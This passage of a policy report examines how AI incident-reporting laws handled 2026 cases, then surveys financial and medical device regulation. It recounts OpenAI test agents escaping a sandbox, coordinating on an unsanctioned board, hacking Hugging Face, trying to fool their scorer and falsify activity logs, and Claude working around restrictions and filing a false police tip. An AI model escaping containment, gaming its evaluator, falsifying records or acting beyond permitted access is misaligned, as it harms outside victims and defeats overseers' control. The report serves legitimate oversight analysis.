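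Newsom recently signed two bills that lay some of the groundwork. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The new recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide what happens to them.

A wider reporting duty would be the easiest part to adopt, since Cal OES already has a portal and staff. It would close the largest gap in SB 53 by counting theft of model weights and escapes from test environments as critical safety incidents, even when nobody is hurt. A shutdown order would be harder to enforce, because it could stop a model in a company's own data centres but not copies on foreign servers.

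## The 2026 agent break-ins as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. A law meant to give early warning of extreme AI risk would need to require reports of events like this one, in which a developer loses control of capable agents for days but no catastrophe follows. Existing laws did badly by that standard. California officials said that SB 53 did not require a report, and lawyers still disagree about whether the EU AI Act did.

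### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and had cut the models off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents got online from 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

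Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

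The investigation also corrected the account of the agents' motive. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been trying to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. An authority with only the first statement would have misunderstood why the agents attacked.

An internal research model, which OpenAI says it never intended to release, carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, accounted for roughly 5%, according to a summary of the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026), but its small share still mattered in Europe.

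### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using a message board, and some agents were getting online without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents were probing the internal network; the staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service; they took it offline, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
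| 16 July | Hugging Face and the public | An autonomous agent had broken in, but nobody knew whose |
| 20 July | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | The agent was probably OpenAI's |
| By 21 July | European Commission | OpenAI's models had caused an incident |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI named its own models |
| 10 August | California's legislature | State officials did not think SB 53 required a report |
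| 26 August | The public | OpenAI had missed warnings in May and June |

Some OpenAI staff had therefore seen agents misbehave about six weeks before the attack. The technical report concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp in early July how significant the message board was.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to go public. It had gone to law enforcement before anyone identified OpenAI as the source, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said it did not know which model was behind the attack, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) recounts. The next day OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI took another three days to find that its own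 agents were probably responsible.

For those four days, outsiders could not rule out a hostile government. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said people would probably call the same intrusion "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" if a foreign state had been behind it. The US-China incident channel did not exist yet, and because its threshold is undefined, it is unclear whether such a case would qualify today.

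The Commission's part of the timeline is less certain than the rest. An official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, OpenAI was well within the five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, counting from 20 July. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also talked to law enforcement and other government authorities. No public account shows that either OpenAI or the US government warned any country outside the EU.

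### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the state emergency office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Cal OES later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark specifies which condition the attack failed to meet, but there are few possibilities under the statute.

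Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, so they do not apply to the break-ins. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide this fourth kind into three conditions and find each uncertain.

First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. By late August there was evidence that they had. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their activity, and had succeeded in small ways in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. But the agents were mostly trying to mislead the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that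 they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The statute does not specify whether fooling OpenAI's software counts as deceiving OpenAI.

Second, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED takes this to exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking skills on set tasks, not deception, let alone an attack on a real company.

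The third condition, that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the break-in far removed from the mass harm that the statute describes. The break-in arguably fits one of the statute's listed routes to catastrophe, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, since hundreds of agents carried it out together. But someone would still have to show that it made mass harm more likely, and stolen code is weak evidence of that.

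Cal OES's conclusion was therefore defensible on 10 August. The evidence of falsified records now makes it harder to defend, but nothing public suggests that the office has reconsidered it.

Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that the law requires a company to report only after it knows whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk has grown, although reports are meant to help people find that out. A report would also have contained little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what an authority would want to know, including how long detection took and whether the company had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI's technical report covered both, but it came out 36 days after the first disclosure, and only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

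New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would not have settled the matter even if they had been in force. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which could have found the warnings from May. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. In August, after the attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

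### The European dispute

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but that does not prove it had to. A company in doubt may prefer to report, since the Commission says that doing so is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal.

One dispute is whether the Hugging Face attack was severe enough to count as a serious incident under the AI Act. A serious incident must lead to one of the harms listed in the act, and DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, pointed out that many of the terms in that list are vague or undefined. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the attack arguably caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

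The other dispute, over scope, has larger consequences. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Anselm Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules altogether. Zhang Ying (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, raises a similar concern based on the act's definitions. The act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or prototyping. Together, these definitions may leave no one with a duty to report.

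Andrš (2026) takes the opposite view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the act may cover models a company never releases. Article 2(8) offers some support, because its exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But OpenAI had planned a closed test, so a regulator would have to argue that an accident turned it into a real-world one.

The Commission has a stronger case with the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, points out that this model was on sale in Europe and that its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. This may also explain why Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the duty depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, it rests on a model that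 did about a twentieth of the work in the attack. Had OpenAI tested only its internal model that week, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same attack, but the case for a compulsory report would have been much weaker.

OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. On 21 July it used the term "pre-release model", which sounds like a product planned for release. A week later it said the model was a research prototype never meant for the public. The correction may be accurate, but it also makes the act less likely to apply to the model.

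No court has ruled on these questions. The text of the exemption supports Küsters's interpretation when every model involved is unreleased. That is a serious weakness in the rules, because unreleased models are often the most capable and may run with fewer safeguards.

### The other incidents

In May, OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers, rather than OpenAI, announced this on 11 September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément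 aux règles*.

OpenAI did not necessarily break the law by not reporting the incident. By its account, nothing serious happened, and even by the researchers' account, it is hard to say which of the listed harms occurred. But OpenAI had also not reported that its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv infers that the company interprets its duty to report fairly narrowly. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the German case either.

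OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that it waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. None of the American, European or Chinese reporting laws would have required it to tell Australia's government. Australia belongs to the international network of testing institutes, but membership carries no duty to warn.

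Anthropic came forward itself at the end of July, saying that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). On 9 October it published a second disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

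One of those cases shows the risk of relying on companies to notice incidents. In July a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police filed it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned what had happened about two months later and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

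Google was slower to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public only after nearly two months, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### What the authorities did

The European Commission was the first regulator to act, though it had been able to enforce the relevant rules only since 2 August. By the end of that month it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

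OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and put formal questions to both companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The general requests ask, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can be fined for refusing a request or giving misleading answers, whatever the outcome of the main case. That gives the Commission a way to get information even while lawyers argue over Article 2(8). The questioning was still in the news on 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered it. By 5 December the Commission had announced no fine and no finding that either company broke the law.

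State prosecutors took the first official steps in the United States. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case is at an early stage, with no public ruling.

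California's two positions are compatible. Cal OES said that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, and the lawsuit is about whether OpenAI should have prevented it. But the situation is awkward for the state, which is suing over an attack that its own AI safety law did not require anyone to report.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The inquiry continues, and the agency has announced no charges.

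Criminal law has played little part. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

### Definitions, detection and incentives

These incidents went unreported, or came out late, for different reasons. In some cases, the company knew but no law clearly required a report. In others, nobody at the company understood what was happening. In others still, the company knew and could easily have told the people affected, but waited.

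The Hugging Face attack showed the problem with definitions most clearly. Suppose California had already required reports of any escape from a test environment, harmful or not, and had counted the first alert on 27 June as one. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Under the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the attack. A wider definition would therefore have given a useful warning only with a shorter deadline.

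Even then, the warning would have depended on detection. On 27 June the on-call staff linked the activity to the hacking test and saw no need to stop it. A duty to report that begins when a company discovers an incident does not begin if staff treat the incident as an ordinary side effect of a test. Two other cases raise the same difficulty. Outsiders had to reveal the RubyGems incident, and Anthropic took about two months to deal with the false police tip. Widening a law's definitions would not make a company recognise what its agents are doing, but a law could at least require monitoring of internal tests and say which alerts must reach a senior person.

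The Medicare case is mainly about incentives. OpenAI had found the breach, and no legal definition prevented it from sending a warning. It said it wanted to finish its investigation first, which is understandable, because an early account may be wrong and may later appear in a lawsuit. The EU's Code of Practice handles this problem quite well through staged reports, but Australia had no right to require such reports from OpenAI.

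Voluntary reporting also exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones, as Arnold and Llerena warn. Anthropic published its incidents and then faced questions from Brussels and a demand for testimony from Washington. A developer that had found the same behaviour and kept quiet would have faced neither. This may be one reason OpenAI now wants a stronger law, since a compulsory rule would make its competitors disclose their incidents too.

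Outside investigators feel the same pressure. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. Their review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation worked, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments, and they say the report marks any redaction important to their conclusions. But they also admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their findings, and their openness about this is a reason to believe them. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to weigh that concern.

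## Binding rules in finance

Banking supervisors have a legal right of access, which OpenAI's outside investigators lacked. They can inspect a bank's systems, read its records and question its staff without an invitation. Banking rules therefore bind some uses of AI more strongly than most arrangements that governments have designed for AI itself. But these rules exist to protect customers and the financial system, so they barely address what a frontier model can do.

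### Licences, supervisors and capital

A bank needs a licence to operate, and the authority that grants the licence continues to supervise the bank afterwards. Large banks deal with the same supervisory teams year after year, so the supervisors already know how the bank works when a crisis begins.

Supervisors can also penalize banks financially for operational failures. In 2022, British regulators fined the bank TSB £48.65 million over a botched move to a new computer system, which had locked customers out of their accounts. A less direct penalty is to require a bank to hold more capital, the part of its funding that absorbs losses, which leaves it less room to lend or pay shareholders. After repeated outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) raised DBS's additional capital requirement to about S$1.6 billion in May 2023. That November it also barred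 DBS from buying new businesses for six months.

Neither case was about AI, and the regulators did not need a special AI law. An AI developer, by contrast, has no licence that a regulator could revoke and no capital requirement that a regulator could increase.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It makes banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset companies responsible for their computer systems, even when a supplier runs them.

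A firm must report every major incident. An incident normally counts as major if it affects a critical service, such as payments, and crosses at least two of these thresholds:

- Customers and transactions: it affects more than 100,000 customers, or more than 10% of the service's customers or daily transactions.
- Duration: it lasts more than 24 hours, or takes a system behind a critical function down for more than two hours.
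- Geography: it affects at least two member states.
- Data: it damages, exposes or blocks access to important data.
- Reputation: it attracts press coverage or repeated complaints, for example.
- Cost: it costs the firm more than €100,000.

A successful malicious intrusion that affects a critical service is major by itself if it could lead to data loss. The firm then sends three reports:

| Report | Deadline | Main content |
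|---|---|---|
| Initial | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | What happened and which services it affects |
| Intermediate | 72 hours after the initial report | Effects, response and progress of recovery |
| Final | One month after the latest intermediate report | Root cause, costs and repairs |

If a firm first judges an incident minor and changes its mind after the first day, it must report the incident within four hours of reclassifying it. The sequence resembles the staged reports in the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, but banks have much less time to file the first report. They also have numerical thresholds for judging how serious an incident is, which leaves less room for the kind of argument that followed the Hugging Face attack.

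DORA also requires firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The most important firms, selected by authorities, must undergo a harder test at least every three years, in which hired specialists attack their live systems with the methods of real hackers. The specialists could use an AI agent in this test, though DORA does not require it.

### Direct oversight of suppliers

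Many banks buy computing from the same few companies, so a single failure can reach all of them. Suppliers and other outside firms caused a third of the technology failures recorded in the first annual DORA report, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). To reduce this risk, DORA lets the three EU financial authorities supervise critical suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities start from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then judge how much the financial system depends on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it.

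EU financial supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. It does include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, in most cases through their cloud or European businesses, and all four also develop AI models. Overseers can examine how well Google Cloud manages risks to the services it sells to banks, which may include access to Google's models. They have no mandate to assess whether those models could help someone build a weapon.

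A supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be €1 million a day. But overseers can only recommend changes to how the supplier works. If it refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it, but they would hesitate to cut hundreds of banks off from their main cloud provider.

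Suppliers based outside the EU are also difficult to supervise. Banks may keep using one that has been designated critical only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation. Even so, Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators would have over American cloud providers.

The list also leaves out companies that supply the designated suppliers. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that a global outage on the day the list was published showed how much services depend on such companies, and suggests that overseers could reach them by checking how the designated suppliers choose subcontractors. An AI developer whose model reaches banks through a cloud company is in the same position.

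Britain is expanding a similar regime. The Treasury named five more critical suppliers on 17 November 2026, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

### American guidance on models

American bank regulators have had a policy on faulty models since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance SR 11-7. It defined a model broadly, as a method that uses statistical, economic or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates, so it covered machine learning without amendment. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have models checked by people who had not built them, and compare the models' predictions with what later happened. The guidance was not law, but banks had a strong reason to follow it because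 examiners used it to judge their risk management.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced their guidance on model risk management. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It covers ordinary machine learning but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It is also softer than the old guidance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency involved, said that it "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it, according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

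Bank supervisors will still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law, according to KPMG. A bank that let an untested agent approve large payments could therefore still face an objection, but its examiner would have no specific text to cite.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. A validator can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and the 2011 methods are of little use for validating that. The agencies said they would ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned, and found that national approaches to AI risk in banking were increasingly diverging. For now, the largest American banks have much less official guidance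 on generative and agentic AI, their fastest-changing systems, than on their older models.

### Credit scores in Europe, outages in Singapore

The EU's AI Act classifies software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used only to detect fraud. Its developer must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and rejected applicants can ask for an explanation. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. Financial supervisors will normally enforce them on banks, and the maximum fines are the same as for general-purpose models.

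The Act's rules matter here because they give financial supervisors a legal way to obtain a model's documentation, which few authorities have for any AI system. A biased credit score can harm the person refused a loan, but that harm has little to do with extreme AI risk.

Singapore puts more weight on keeping services running. Binding notices from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) require a bank to report a serious technology failure or cyberattack within one hour of discovering it and explain the cause within 14 days. They also limit each critical system to four hours of unplanned downtime in any twelve months. In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk that, unlike the American ones, cover generative AI and agents. Breaking a guideline is not an offence, but MAS considers compliance when it rates a bank's overall risk.

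### How Basel standards become law

Each of these regimes applies only within its own jurisdiction, but large banks operate across borders. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision tries to close that gap by bringing together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. It is not based on a treaty, and its decisions have no legal force.

The Committee's members agree on standards, usually by consensus, and promise to apply them at home. To make them law, the EU passes legislation, while American agencies propose a rule, take public comments and vote. The Committee publishes each member's progress, and teams from other members grade the resulting rules. Foreign supervisors and investors may also be more suspicious of banks from a country with weak rules, which gives governments a reason to comply even without a formal penalty. Many countries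 outside the Committee have adopted its standards too.

Adoption is uneven. Members agreed to apply the final part of Basel III, the package of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, from January 2023. The EU started two years late and put off the part on trading risks until 2027. Britain chose to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed rules in 2023, met fierce opposition from banks and started again with a new proposal in 2026. The grades have not always led to change. In 2014, assessors found the EU "materially non-compliant" with the Basel capital rules, the second-lowest of four grades, but it faced no sanction.

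Basel's capital rules deal with AI only indirectly. They require banks to hold capital for operational risk, which means losses from failed systems, human error or outside attacks. The standard formula depends on a bank's size and past losses. The EU and Britain leave out past losses, so two banks of the same size there need the same basic amount, even if only one lets AI agents move money. A supervisor can add a surcharge, as MAS did with DBS, but usually does so only after something has gone wrong.

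### The Financial Stability Board's work on AI

The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. Its members include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, among them the United States and China. It therefore gives U.S. and Chinese officials a regular meeting where they discuss frontier models, which the network of AI testing institutes does not.

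The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no more legal power than the Basel Committee. It studied AI in finance in 2017 and 2024. In October 2025 it found that many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the risks, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

The main product so far of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a list of twelve AI practices for financial firms, which it published as a draft in June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. Four concern a firm's overall management of AI, such as the duties of its board. Six cover an AI system from selection to daily use, including data, testing and human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and dependence on outside AI suppliers. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls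 the practices a menu and says they are not an international standard. The law firm Orrick (2026) adds that the FSB did not develop them to address the risks of frontier models, though some would help.

Any work on frontier models will come later. In November 2026 the FSB said that advanced models had raised risks to the financial system, and made AI a priority for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). Its detailed plan is due early in 2027. In a note to its statement, the FSB explains that some jurisdictions call AI "super intelligence", so the disagreement over terminology now involves central bankers too.

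Any future FSB standard on AI would probably face the same uneven adoption as Basel III. 日本時事新聞 also describes a 2025 FSB review that found serious gaps and inconsistencies in national rules on global stablecoins (digital tokens tied to ordinary currencies). *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that another review, in October 2026, found that members had not fully put in place public funding to support failing banks. The second finding is more worrying because such funding addresses a danger that finance ministries remember from 2008.

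### How finance responded to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and held it back from general release. Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington the following week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and heads the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that the global monetary system was not ready for the risks of AI.

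At first, officials had mostly questions about Anthropic's Mythos model. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) quotes Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), on what might happen if the model fell into the wrong hands. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given early access by invitation to a small group of American technology, security and financial firms so that they could prepare defences. Most European supervisors and banks therefore had to plan for a model they could not examine.

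Bailey asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members, and the company agreed, according to FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks*. This is notable because those members include Chinese authorities. No law required the briefing, and a request from the chair of an existing body was enough. But a briefing is a much smaller concession than access to the model.

On 1 June the Financial Stability Board (2026) pointed out that banks need to repair software flaws before attackers find them, but that rushed or badly executed repairs may add to the damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them at banks.

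The ECB went beyond advice when it wrote on 7 July to the chief executives of the large euro-area banks it supervises, asking them to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with models like Mythos. The letter relied on duties that banks already had under DORA, as the law firm Linklaters (2026) explains. The ECB therefore needed no new legislation, and it sent the letter three months after Mythos was announced. This is the best evidence in this episode for the value of sectoral rules.

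The G7's financial authorities also rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, according to the Bank of Canada (2026). The exercise belongs to a series that began before Mythos, so it would probably have happened without it. The US Treasury (2026) says the G7 has adopted a long-term plan for more frequent exercises. China does not take part in these exercises, although the Treasury also leads the AI talks with Beijing.

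By late August, Bailey had begun to look beyond banks. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, he urged governments to support the safe release of frontier models as a priority (Financial Stability Board, 2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also told firms and their suppliers to prepare for several of them failing at once. Financial supervisors have powers over this kind of preparation but not over model releases. The US order that restricted Mythos in June, for example, came from the Commerce Department.

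Financial officials thus coordinated quickly on how to withstand a dangerous capability, but had almost no influence over who could obtain it. They had advantages that officials in other sectors may lack. They already knew one another, their next meeting happened to be a week away, and they all had an interest in keeping the banks open.

### A failure at a shared supplier

Suppose forty European banks screen payments for fraud with the same AI model, which they buy through a software vendor. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the model's developer installs an update. The model starts flagging ordinary payments as suspicious and blocks 6% of each bank's customers. The vendor restores the old version at 10.30.

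Five of the banks are large, with 2 million customers each. At each one, 120,000 customers cannot pay, which exceeds the threshold of 100,000. Many complain, so the bank also crosses the reputation threshold, and the incident is major. If a bank classifies the incident as major at 1 p.m., its first report is due by 5 p.m.

The other 35 banks have 300,000 customers each and must each turn away 18,000. Their customers complain too, but 18,000 is below both customer thresholds, and the failure lasted less than two hours. If the failure costs each bank less than €100,000 and crosses no other threshold, none of them has to report it. The five large banks account for 600,000 blocked customers and the 35 small ones for 630,000, so more than half of the people affected would be missing from the compulsory reports.

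Supervisors could still work out what had happened. The large banks must name the cause in their final reports, and the contract registers show which other firms use the same vendor. The EU also has a framework for coordinating responses to cyber incidents that threaten the whole financial system, which began operating in 2025, according to PwC Legal (2026). DORA requires banks to have exit plans for vendors that support critical functions, so supervisors could ask all forty how they would manage without this vendor.

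They would learn much less about the model. If the same update had also made it far better at breaking into computers, payment screening would not reveal that, and none of DORA's thresholds concerns what a model can do. Because the developer is not a designated supplier, it has no direct duties to the overseers, and its only duties to the banks are those secured by the vendor's contracts. The reporting duties on AI developers would probably not help either, since the ninety minutes of blocked payments hurt nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt infrastructure.

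A slow failure could go unnoticed for longer. If the update let 1% more fraud through instead of blocking honest customers, there would be no outage and few immediate complaints. Careful monitoring might find the problem after some weeks. SR 11-7 recommended that kind of monitoring, but the American guidance no longer covers it for generative models.

DORA works better when the AI is the attacker. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had instead broken into a European bank's payment system and put customer data at risk, the bank would have had to report the intrusion within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than a day after noticing it. It would not have had to prove deception or wait for an injury. But the duty to report would have fallen on the victim, which, like Hugging Face, would not have known whose agents were responsible.

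## Binding rules in healthcare

Medical device regulators authorise individual products, whereas financial supervisors license firms. In the United States and the European Union, a company cannot sell most diagnostic AI until someone outside the company has reviewed the evidence that it works. Once the product is on sale, the company must report serious failures.

### How software becomes a medical device

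American law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, whatever technology it uses. An image classifier sold to find tumours is therefore a device, while one sold to sort holiday photos is not. This makes sense for a safety regulator, because whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the product is used for. EU law also relies on the intended purpose, which it takes from the maker's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation.

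Some software for doctors and nurses escapes the American definition. Congress set four conditions in 2016, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
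- It supports a health professional's decisions or recommends what to do.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions without asking for public comment. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) gives an example of how fine the distinctions have become. A program needs no authorisation to estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does need authorisation to predict trouble within the next 24 hours. The FDA also let wearables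 estimate blood pressure without review if their makers offer the figure only for wellness. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the old policy was sometimes too strict, but they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

### Why a general chatbot can fall outside

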